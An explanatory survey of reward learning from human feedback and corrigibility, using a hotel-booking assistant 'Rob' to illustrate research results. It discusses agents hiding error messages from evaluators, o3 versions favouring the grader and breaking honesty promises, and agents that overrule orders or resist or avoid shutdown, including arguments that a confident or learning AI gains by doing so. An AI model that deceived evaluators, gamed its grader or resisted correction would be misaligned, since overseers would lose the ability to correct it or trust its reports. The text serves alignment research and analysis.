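The fitted model ranks answers by average value in some cases, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. Random errors of judgement may come close to meeting these conditions. The travellers' deviations don't, because the travellers disagree far more about B than about A.

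Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. These users would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the grant. Maximising average value would avoid this, but the researchers note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

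The researchers tested their theory on a public dataset in which evaluators had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not show which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then gave the model pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

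They also built a version that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context affects people's judgements of that answer. Developers can be cautious by scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched evaluators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
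| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions helped only when the researchers used them cautiously. They also showed that the data mixed two standards. In another version of the method, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness data and 77% with the harmlessness data, but only 53% with the two combined. These tests covered reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

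### Preferences that no single reward function fits

Pooled preferences can also go round in a circle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers, in which two thirds of the pooled choices favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. This could happen if three equal groups of evaluators ranked them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each group is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce the pooled choices. To match them, each score difference around the circle would have to be log 2, but the differences must cancel:

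[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0, not 3 · log 2

The reward model can do no better than give all three answers the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, as if people had no preference, even though they favor one answer in each pair by two to one.

Dong and colleagues show that part of a reward model's excess prediction error comes from features too coarse to tell answers apart, and the rest comes from conflicts such as this cycle. Richer features reduce the first part but can expose more cycles, which tends to increase the second. In experiments with three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with a medium number of features.

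With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, richer features can't make a model's best possible fit worse, because the model can ignore the extra features and reproduce any scores it could have given before. An optimum at an intermediate level of richness therefore has to come from limits on the data, the training or the scores the model may use.

Real votes contain some cycles, but their effect may be small. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in these votes, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), though it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side.

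The best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison on these votes, whereas it would lose 0.08 in the three-answer cycle. A small prediction error is only partly reassuring, because a reward model can predict the choices perfectly and still rank the answer with the lower average value first, as in the original 60/40 example.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps that nobody watches, and its evaluators may see only a short log. In the off-switch games, an AI with private information sometimes did better by not asking. Here, the information that evaluators lack affects what the AI learns from their comparisons.

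*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and makes noisily rational choices based on the average value under that belief. With ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns how good each outcome looks to the evaluator. One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4, and a failed one with hidden errors −5, because it is harder to fix. Installation works half the time, and skipping it is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software.

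| What the agent does | True average value | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Installs and shows any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. It would stop doing so only if the evaluator were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In another example from the paper, the agent prints a long log that nobody wants to read, to prove that an installation worked. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and hiding errors "deceptive inflation". They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any failure of ordinary RLHF must involve at least one of the two. More precisely, suppose the policy that RLHF rates highest isn't truly the best. Compared with a truly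 best policy that RLHF rates lower, it must either make the evaluator overestimate outcomes more while looking better overall, or make her underestimate them less while achieving less.

Suppose the developers know exactly what the evaluator believes and build this into the human model. They can now attribute her low rating of an empty log to her suspicion, but they still can't always recover what she values. Her rating of −0.5 reveals only an average:

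0.9 × value of skipping + 0.1 × value of a hidden failure = −0.5

The true values, 0 and −5, fit this equation, but so do −1 and 4. With the second pair, hiding errors would be the agent's best policy. Lang and colleagues find the same kind of problem in their own version of the example. In general, a change in the values does not affect the feedback if it averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form. Unlike potential shaping, such a change can alter which policy is best.

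The ambiguity sometimes disappears, as in the paper's long-log example. A reward function gives each situation the same value wherever it occurs, so ratings of other logs can supply the missing equations.

Lang and colleagues ran four tests with a simulated evaluator, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy every time. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four, including both tests of the long-log example. They attributed the third success to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also show that a learner with the right belief model can do worse than ordinary RLHF if it picks the wrong reward function from those that fit the comparisons. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

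#### Modelling beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that an evaluator thinks about a limited number of features, since people don't form beliefs about every step an agent might have taken. It also assumes that an outcome's value is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose Alice reads brochures for two hotels, both of which are loud. The first brochure convinces her that the hotel is quiet and luxurious, and she rates the hotel 3. The second makes her think the hotel is loud and luxurious, and she rates that hotel 1.

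If Rob assumes that Alice knows the facts, her ratings look inconsistent. But if he knows what she believed, her false belief does no harm, because he can work out that luxury is worth 1 to her and quiet is worth 2, so the first hotel is really worth 1.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted combination of the features Alice believes she is seeing. Two brochures for quiet, luxurious hotels would not be enough, because quiet and luxury would always appear together. The belief model can be inexact, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one could produce and still leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this. Their main results also assume that people can report how good something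 seems as a number.

### Differences that evaluators overlook

Evaluators may have all the information in front of them and still miss what matters. Xing models this by giving each pair of answers its own level of attention:

log-odds of choosing a over b = default + attention × (value of a − value of b)

The default covers influences such as the order of the answers or a familiar format. The equation is a simplified model motivated by an economic theory in which attention takes effort, but it isn't derived from that theory.

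If evaluators split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to spot. An ordinary reward model treats both cases as a small difference in value. Xing argues that this confusion is most dangerous when an AI misbehaves subtly, because such misbehaviour is important but hard to see.

Limited attention can reverse a ranking even when all evaluators want the same thing and the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to everyone. B and C have the same layout, so C's mistakes stand out when the two are side by side. A has a different layout, which makes it harder to compare with the others.

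| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The fitted model ranks B above A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 64% because it beats C so easily. If attention were the same for every pair, the ranking would be correct.

Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. If the defaults can be anything, any set of values fits any data. If there are no defaults, any values that agree with the majority on each pair still fit. A larger reward model doesn't help, and a prior helps only by adding assumptions that can't be checked against the choices.

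Even when the level of attention is known and there are no defaults, low attention makes learning slow. If evaluators pick the better answer 73% of the time, Xing's bound implies that any method needs at least 4 comparisons to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. Cutting attention to a tenth lowers that rate to 52.5% and raises the minimum to 324 comparisons.

Developers could record how long evaluators take to choose, as well as what they choose. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time gave a little information about the size of the difference, whereas a single choice gave almost none. The experiment tested perception, so we don't yet know how well response times would work for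 judging chatbot answers.

### Biased feedback on rare cases

The questions that evaluators judge badly may also be rare. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers questions drawn independently at random, of which a fraction α are hard. Two possible reward functions differ only on the hard questions. Feedback on the easy ones is a coin flip, and feedback on the hard ones leans one way by a fixed amount ε. After n comparisons, under at least one of the two reward functions, any learner's average loss is at least:

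(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

Here γ is the average loss from acting on the wrong reward function. If 1% of questions are hard and evaluators favour one answer to those 55% of the time, the minimum loss is 0.20γ after 1,000 comparisons and 0.03γ after 10,000. This drop makes it look as if enough data would solve the problem.

However, the proof assumes that the feedback leans in opposite directions under the two reward functions, which doesn't match Gaikwad's own definition of the bias. By that definition, evaluators pick the truly better answer 55% of the time under one reward function and 45% of the time under the other. Suppose the hard questions are about medicines, and 55% of evaluators prefer the more confident answer. This could be because confident answers are better and evaluators are slightly good at noticing, or because they are worse and evaluators are slightly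 fooled. The feedback is identical in both cases, so no amount of it can distinguish them. This is the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner, but limited to 1% of questions.

The formula is still a valid lower bound, but it greatly understates the difficulty. Gaikwad also argues that a learner who could recognise the hard questions would need only a moderate number of comparisons on them, about 460 to reduce the loss to a tenth of γ. That holds if the feedback leans in opposite directions. But under the definition as written, developers would also need some judgements on the hard questions from people they had independent reason to trust.

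### What a reward model's uncertainty covers

Most reward models give only a single score per answer. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) add confidence intervals in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. Their method estimates the reward function together with how reliable different evaluators are. It can then pick the answer whose interval has the highest lower bound. With n comparisons, the expected loss from this cautious rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

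These guarantees assume that all the evaluators share one reward function, a weighted sum of known features, but the travellers do not share one. After 10,000 comparisons between A and B, an ordinary 95% interval for A's lead would run from about 0.37 to 0.45. The interval correctly shows that little doubt remains about the majority's choice, but it does not show that B is worth more on average.

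Developers can also train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or their samples of the data. If the models disagree about an answer, developers have a reason to collect more feedback or be careful. This can work well for answers unlike any in the training data, where each model has to extrapolate.

An ensemble gives no such warning when the feedback is flawed. Suppose developers train ten models, each on its own 1,000 comparisons from the travellers. The chance that even one of them ranks B first is roughly one in a billion, and larger samples would make the models agree more closely. The models also agree if their evaluators all overlook the same mistakes or see the same incomplete logs. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore evidence that the models have enough data of the kind they were given, but not that the data reflects what people want.

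### Training that favours the grader

An AI trained to score well may learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, rather than adopt the aims its developers had in mind when they designed the scoring. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions. The developers then have the same difficulty with the AI that Rob had with Alice.

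To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve such statements in a prompt, or recognise them as a test.

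Each set of documents had to describe what both parties wanted, because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

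They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

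| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership prefers honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it this. It mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

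Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. For gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also can't rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured one party. The grader in their documents was an automated program that scores code, so the results don't show how strongly a reward model fitted to human comparisons would produce the same behaviour. Still, the late version of o3 had learned from the documents what OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted, yet it usually did what it thought the grader would reward.

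## Judging whether the agent will still accept correction

People most need an AI to accept correction when it is confident of something false. But in the off-switch game, the AI's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about human preferences, and learning removes that uncertainty even when what the AI learns is false.

### How the incentive shrinks

Suppose Rob's belief about a booking's value U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. If he couldn't ask Alice, he would book. Asking a rational Alice therefore helps him only when U is negative, and his gain from asking is:

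Δ = E[max(−U, 0)] = σ · φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ(−1/σ) is the probability that the booking is bad for Alice.

| σ | Chance the booking is bad | Gain from asking a rational Alice | Error rate above which Rob won't ask | Noise level β above which Rob won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% | 2 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.125 |
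| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 1 in 560,000 | 0.03 |

The error rates assume that Alice is equally likely to err about any hotel. The last column assumes instead that she is noisily rational, with β = 0 meaning perfectly rational. For a belief with a positive mean μ, Rob then asks only if:

β < σ² / (2μ)

To see why, compare a booking worth u with one worth −u. Rob thinks the good one is exp(2μu/σ²) times as likely as the bad one. Alice is exp(u/β) times as likely to stop the bad one as the good one. Her vetoes prevent more harm than they cause only if the second ratio is larger, which gives the condition above. Halving σ therefore cuts the noise Rob will tolerate in Alice's choices to a quarter. At σ = 1, he will ask her if she turns down a booking worth 1 up to 12% of the time. At σ = 0.25, he will ask her only if she makes that mistake no more than about once in 80 trillion bookings.

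Rob can get there quickly. If he starts at σ = 1 and each observation measures U with a standard error of 1, he reaches σ = 0.5 after three observations and 0.25 after fifteen. This assumes his estimate stays at 1. If the evidence moved it to 0 instead, asking would still gain him 0.10 at σ = 0.25. An agent that has learned a lot will therefore keep asking about close decisions long after it has stopped asking about clear ones.

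### What an agent that has learned the truth does with orders

Milli and colleagues work out how obedience changes over a long series of orders. They define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns on average than it would by following every order.

The ideal robot in their model takes whichever action has the highest average value under its posterior. It disobeys an order only when it expects to gain. If its posterior is correct, its advantage is therefore never negative. They prove that this robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. They also prove that if a robot's estimate converges on the true preferences, its obedience converges on the share of orders that are optimal and its advantage on the largest possible value.

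Suppose Alice wants quiet, so the Garden is worth 3 to her and the Station 1. With a noise level of 1, she orders the Garden 88% of the time. Once Rob has learned what she wants, he follows those orders and overrules the other 12%, which earns her 3 points per trip. Obeying every order would earn her 2.76. If her noise level were 2, he would overrule 27% of her orders and gain her 0.54 points per trip instead of 0.24. The worse she is at choosing, the more she eventually gains from his disobedience, although Milli and colleagues note that he would take longer to learn from noisier orders.

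With his original prior, Rob can start overruling her after only two orders for the Garden. If she then orders the Station, he still books the Garden.

This benefits Alice if Rob is right about her preferences. It also means that an order to switch off has no special status. If we treat shutting down as one more action Alice can order, then once Rob has learned her preferences, he complies only when shutting down is the best thing he could do.

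Milli and colleagues wanted robots to err towards obedience early on, and found that whether they do depends on how they estimate the human's preferences. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, with a limit on how large the weights can be, follows the first order it receives if any allowed set of weights would make that order the best action. A robot that uses the posterior mean, as the ideal robot does, may refuse such an order because of its prior.

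Neither kind of robot will follow an order unless it is best under at least one of the robot's hypotheses. Suppose Rob scores hotels on comfort and quiet, and on both he gives the hostel −1, the Station 0 and the Garden 1. However Rob weights comfort and quiet, either the hostel or the Garden comes first, or all three tie. If Alice tells Rob to choose the Station because it is near her sister, no amount of uncertainty about the weights gives him a reason to prefer it.

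### Correcting an agent that has learned something false

Rob became confident that Alice accepts 90% of his proposals, when she really accepts 70%. She decides to correct him by refusing everything he proposes. The only other rate he considers is 30%, so each refusal divides the odds in favour of 90% by 7.

| Typical proposals so far | Odds in favour of 90% | Refusals in a row that bring him below even odds |
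|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 to 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 10⁴⁰ to 1 | 48 |

The number of refusals she needs grows in proportion to the evidence he has already misread. If her preferences really changed and she began accepting only 30% of proposals, he would typically need 9 proposals to get back to even odds in the first case and 90 in the second.

Opposing evidence will lower a Bayesian agent's confidence in a hypothesis only if another of its hypotheses predicts that evidence better. Alice's refusals eventually change Rob's mind, but they move him towards the 30% hypothesis, which is also false.

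A more capable reasoner might not need 48 refusals. Under the 90% hypothesis, nine refusals in a row have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, and a sensible person would start looking for an explanation they had missed. Bayes' rule can't generate one, so Rob would need another procedure for proposing new hypotheses.

### Systems with a mistake in them

Uncertainty also doesn't help when the mistake is in something the agent treats as certain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) adds programming errors to the model that Milli and colleagues use. The AI is unsure about one parameter θ of a person's reward function, has the correct prior for θ, and updates on her orders by Bayes' rule. But in 10% of systems, a sign error has corrupted the formula that turns θ into rewards, and the AI assigns zero probability to this error.

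Here is Carey's first game as a hotel booking. Alice either has a dangerous allergy to cats (θ = 1) or doesn't (θ = 0), with equal probability, and only she knows which. Rob can book a plain hotel, worth 1 to her, or a guesthouse full of cats:

true value of the guesthouse = 2 − 52θ

value according to a faulty Rob = 2 + 52θ

If Alice has the allergy, the guesthouse is worth −50 to her, but a faulty Rob calculates its value as 54. If she doesn't have the allergy, it is worth 2 to her, and he also calculates 2. A faulty Rob therefore books the guesthouse whatever she orders, and evidence of her allergy raises his estimate of its value.

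The sign error and the allergy coincide in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever Alice does. With the best possible orders, it is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that Alice can use once Rob is on his way to making the bad booking, and tries several ways of getting a faulty system to respect it.

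| Version of the game | What a faulty system does if Alice has the allergy and orders a shutdown | Can Alice's average result be positive? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey | Ignores her | No |
| The designers hard-code obedience, and the AI can't avoid the switch | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 with a simple plan |
| They hard-code obedience, but the AI can avoid the switch | Avoids it | No |
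| They also give the AI a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as sound systems also do | No, it is 0 |
| Shutting down pays what the AI expected from carrying on, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 with the same plan |
| The same payment, but avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | Avoids it | No |

In the plan that earns 0.9, Alice orders the plain hotel and then orders a shutdown if Rob heads for the guesthouse. The 90% of systems that work properly earn 1, and the faulty ones shut down and earn 0.

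The last two rows use utility indifference, which compensates an AI for shutting down so that it has no reason to resist. In Carey's version, a tiny change in how much the AI gains or loses by avoiding the switch decides whether this works. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, because an AI might find another use for the hardware that runs the switch. Designers could try to make the AI exactly indifferent and have it defer to people whenever there is a tie, but then it would defer every time it could shut down and lose all autonomy.

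The negative averages depend on Carey's numbers. In the first game, Alice's average is positive if fewer than about 6% of systems are faulty. But at any error rate, the systems that ignore her are the faulty ones, which she would most want to stop.

These results are consistent with the theorems of Milli and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Carey explains that those theorems assume the AI has the correct posterior, and a faulty reward formula makes the posterior wrong. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about how easily the off-switch result fails, an adviser to the project replies that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. Carey answers that people want an off switch for the cases where something has gone wrong, so it should depend on a small module that programmers can verify rather than on the whole prior and reward function being free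 of errors.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, an AI alignment organisation, argues that an uncertain AI has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned much, because it expects to learn more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates the argument with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one.

The AI starts to pursue the first function, and its programmers move towards the off switch. It takes this as evidence that the first function is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. It could now pursue one of them, look for a compromise, or shut down and let people pursue what they want. It prefers to shut down if:

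average value of its best compromise < average value of what people would achieve without it

Suppose the AI could score 100 on either of two functions, but only by scoring 0 on the other. Guessing which one is true, or splitting its effort evenly, would average 50. If people would score 60 on the true function, the AI does best to shut down, even though it is much more capable than they are. With more functions, its compromises would usually be worse, so it would have more reason to let people take over.

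But the AI could instead avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is true, and then score close to 100. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it behaves like an AI with a fixed objective. If it is still uncertain, it averages over the possible functions, as Rob did when he chose between the Station and the Garden by their average values.

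Designers might try to block this option by making the AI believe that it can't learn the true function from people. Arbital argues that this would undermine the AI's original reason to defer. The AI was willing to shut down because it expected people's choices to score well on the true function. If they do, the AI can learn about that function from those choices.

#### The argument applied to Rob

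Suppose Rob again can't tell whether Alice wants quiet or luxury, and he thinks the two are equally likely. As before, the right hotel is worth 2 to her and she picks it 88% of the time, so booking for herself earns her 1.76 on average. Rob's guess would earn her an average of 1, so for a single trip he would rather she switched him off and booked the hotel herself.

Suppose she has 100 trips ahead. If she switches Rob off, he expects her to earn about 176 points. If he stays on, he can follow her choices for five trips and then always book the kind of hotel she chose most often. That kind is the right one 98.6% of the time, so he expects to earn her about 196 points. So even before he has learned anything, he will resist being switched off unless the penalty for resisting is more than about 20 points.

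If one of Rob's hypotheses is true, staying on is also better for Alice on average. But suppose she actually wants to be near her sister, and she reaches for the switch because Rob keeps sending her across town. She would have no reason to reach for it under either hypothesis. If doing so would be an equally unlikely slip under both, Bayes' rule leaves his odds unchanged, and he still expects to earn her 196.

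A wider hypothesis space could change Rob's decision. Suppose he also gives 5% probability to the hypothesis that Alice loses 2 points per trip if he stays on. If she is 99 times as likely to reach for the switch under this hypothesis as under the others, seeing her reach for it raises the hypothesis's probability to 84%, and he does better to shut down. Rob's decision therefore depends on whether his designers gave him a hypothesis under which leaving him on is a mistake.

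*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a milder kind of resistance. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot infers that the first action is harmful and doesn't take it, but instead of shutting down, it prefers to do nothing for a round and then propose the second. The problem disappears if the person can also answer "wait". An order to shut down then means that neither action is worth taking, so a robot that trusts her has no reason to stay on.

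#### Russell's replies

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) put Yudkowsky's argument to Russell and published an exchange between them. Its example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the colour is and then goes ahead with its plan.

Russell replied that an AI could be certain of such an objective only if its prior gave every other objective zero probability. He also applied the off-switch theorem to staying on to observe. An uncertain AI should ask permission for that too, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. And if the AI's final objective were so close to the true one that people still got 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be far better off than without the AI.

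Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop listening before it is certain, if it expects that further evidence isn't worth collecting. He also thinks that every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on an objective far from human values, and that even an AI with a perfect rule would not let people edit that rule.

Astral Codex Ten identifies the main question as whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of people that those people can no longer correct. The examples in earlier sections show that this can happen with simple learners. They also weaken Russell's 99.9% reply, because the hypothesis that best predicts Alice's choices can still lead to bad advice for her. They don't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that every available rule would end in disaster. Whether a rule would do so depends on how far the learned objective is from the true one and how much power the AI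 has.

### Whether this counts against uncertainty

Some defenders of reward uncertainty think the argument is a weak objection to their approach. They argue that an AI that refuses to shut down believes shutdown would be bad by the true reward function. If it is right, people lose nothing by its refusal. If it is wrong, the cause is a bad prior, a wrong human model or a bug, and such mistakes would cause trouble for almost any approach to alignment. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly argues that deference in the limit fails because of misspecification, and that an irrational person causes little trouble if the AI knows exactly how she is irrational.

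This diagnosis fits all the examples above, but it also implies that uncertainty can't give many researchers what they want from correctable AI. They doubt that they can specify a prior and a human model without serious errors. They hoped that an AI that accepts correction would let them manage without solving what they see as the hard part, which is finding a learning procedure that gives the right answer after unlimited evidence. But whether an uncertain AI goes on deferring when it should depends on that same procedure. Arbital accepts that if designers had a prior that reliably led to the true values, they could let the AI learn and act freely.

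Uncertainty could still be useful while the agent has much to learn. Designers could retrain or replace it before its beliefs narrow, and improve their models of people in the meantime. This is more promising for a hotel assistant than for a system that can foresee and prevent its replacement. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* who doesn't find Yudkowsky's argument compelling makes a similar point, that a distribution over reward functions makes a difference only while there is still information to gain.

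Another reply is that nobody should want an agent with true beliefs to defer endlessly. An assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, and one that always let Alice overrule it would repeat all her mistakes. If she corrects it only when she has good reason, a well-calibrated agent will keep treating her corrections as evidence.

This is persuasive if the beliefs are true. An agent's confidence is no evidence that they are, so people need other evidence before they can safely let it stop deferring to them.

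*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* says that a lasting solution would require the agent to remain aware that it may be flawed, even as it learns about the world and corrects its other errors. A toy prior that never updates a particular abstract belief is easy to construct. Building this into a general-purpose reasoner would be much harder, because such a reasoner has to become confident about most other things. Arbital adds that the agent would have to expect its own conclusions to be worse than people's even after taking that expectation into account.

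Researchers have also looked for reasons for an agent to accept shutdown that don't depend on uncertainty about the objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with incomplete preferences, which would be neutral between running for a shorter or a longer time. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a framework by Nayebi ranks several utilities in strict order of priority and thereby provably meets a set of criteria for accepting correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) develops that approach in a version of the partially observable off-switch game. Learning more about Alice need not weaken such an agent's reason to accept shutdown, but its designers still have to implement it correctly.

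If an agent defers only because it is uncertain, what to expect from it depends on both how confident it is and whether its beliefs are true. In this table, "right" means that the agent's hypotheses include the human's true preferences and its model of the human is correct.

| Its beliefs | Its confidence | Deference to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Uncertain | It asks when Alice's vetoes prevent more harm than they cause and the question is worth the burden. It may resist a shutdown if it expects to serve her better after learning more. |
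| Right | Confident | It overrules orders that it judges to be mistakes, including an order to shut down, and on average she gains. |
| Wrong | Uncertain | It defers on questions that its hypotheses leave open. It may ignore her about anything they take for granted, as Carey's faulty systems do. |
| Wrong | Confident | It treats her objections as errors, and may need a very large number of them to change its mind. She needs a means of stopping it that doesn't depend on its beliefs. |

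## Detecting a wrong model and limiting the damage

A narrow posterior shows only that one hypothesis fits the evidence much better than the alternatives. Rob became almost certain that Alice accepts 90% of his proposals, when she accepts 70%, because his only other hypothesis was that she accepts 30%. To find out whether the favored hypothesis is accurate, his designers have to compare its predictions with choices Alice made that he hasn't learned from.

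### Predicting fresh behaviour

Suppose the designers freeze Rob's beliefs after 50 proposals and record Alice's answers to the next 50. If he were right, she would refuse about 5. They decide in advance to treat 10 or more refusals as a sign that his model is wrong. If the model were correct, there would be only a 2.5% chance of that many refusals. Because Alice really refuses 30% of proposals, they have a 96% chance of catching his mistake. If they instead used 20 new proposals and a threshold of 5 or more refusals, they would have a 76% chance of catching it and a 4% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct model.

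They can also score the forecasts by the average of −log(probability given to what Alice did), where lower is better. Rob's 90% forecast scores 0.76 nats per proposal, while a 70% forecast would score 0.61 and a 50% forecast 0.69. Rob is therefore nearly certain of a hypothesis that predicts Alice worse than a coin toss does. The forecasts have to be scored on new answers because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any answers it was fitted to.

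Laidlaw and colleagues ran a check of this kind to choose a human model for their Minecraft assistant. They recorded five people building houses, alone or with a human helper, and measured how well eight models predicted each action. They also let each model build houses alone and compared its speed with that of real people. Here are four of the eight:

| Human model | Prediction error per action when people built alone | Share of the house built after 5 minutes |
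|---|---|---|
| Roughly noisily rational | 12.2 | 96% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.9 | 97% |
| Imitates recorded people | 1.9 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 44% |
| Real people | | 42% |

The approximately noisily rational model predicted people worst, so the many methods that assume noisy rationality may be relying on a poor model of people. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but it built far too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. A model can therefore predict single actions well and still misrepresent how people behave over many actions. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which did well on both single actions and longer sequences.

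Predictive checks can't distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions. The short-sighted Alice booked the Garden 27% of the time, as Rob's false hypothesis predicted, so that hypothesis would pass any check on bookings she paid for in advance. A check also can't cover situations Alice has never faced.

Designers can reduce both problems by holding back whole kinds of situation instead of a random sample of choices. Suppose they set aside 20 bookings that the short-sighted Alice paid for at checkout. Rob would expect her to have chosen the Garden about 5 times, but she would typically have chosen it about 12 times. If quiet and luxury go together in every hotel on record, the records contain no situation that separates the two, and the designers have to create one by choosing a question that does.

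### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues describe a check that a robot can run on itself. The robot obeys its first B orders, whatever it thinks of them. For each order, it finds the preferences that would make that order most likely, ignoring all the others, and checks whether the order is the best action under those preferences. With maximum likelihood, an order fails this check only if no weights could make it best. If s is the share of trial orders that pass, the robot then follows this rule:

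- If s is above 1 − ε, for some small ε, it starts acting on its own estimate of the person's preferences.
- If s is below 1 − ε, it goes on obeying every order.

In simulations with ten trial orders, robots with missing features earned more with this rule than without it, and robots with the right features did equally well either way. The rule wouldn't work with the posterior mean, because the prior alone could then make an order fail.

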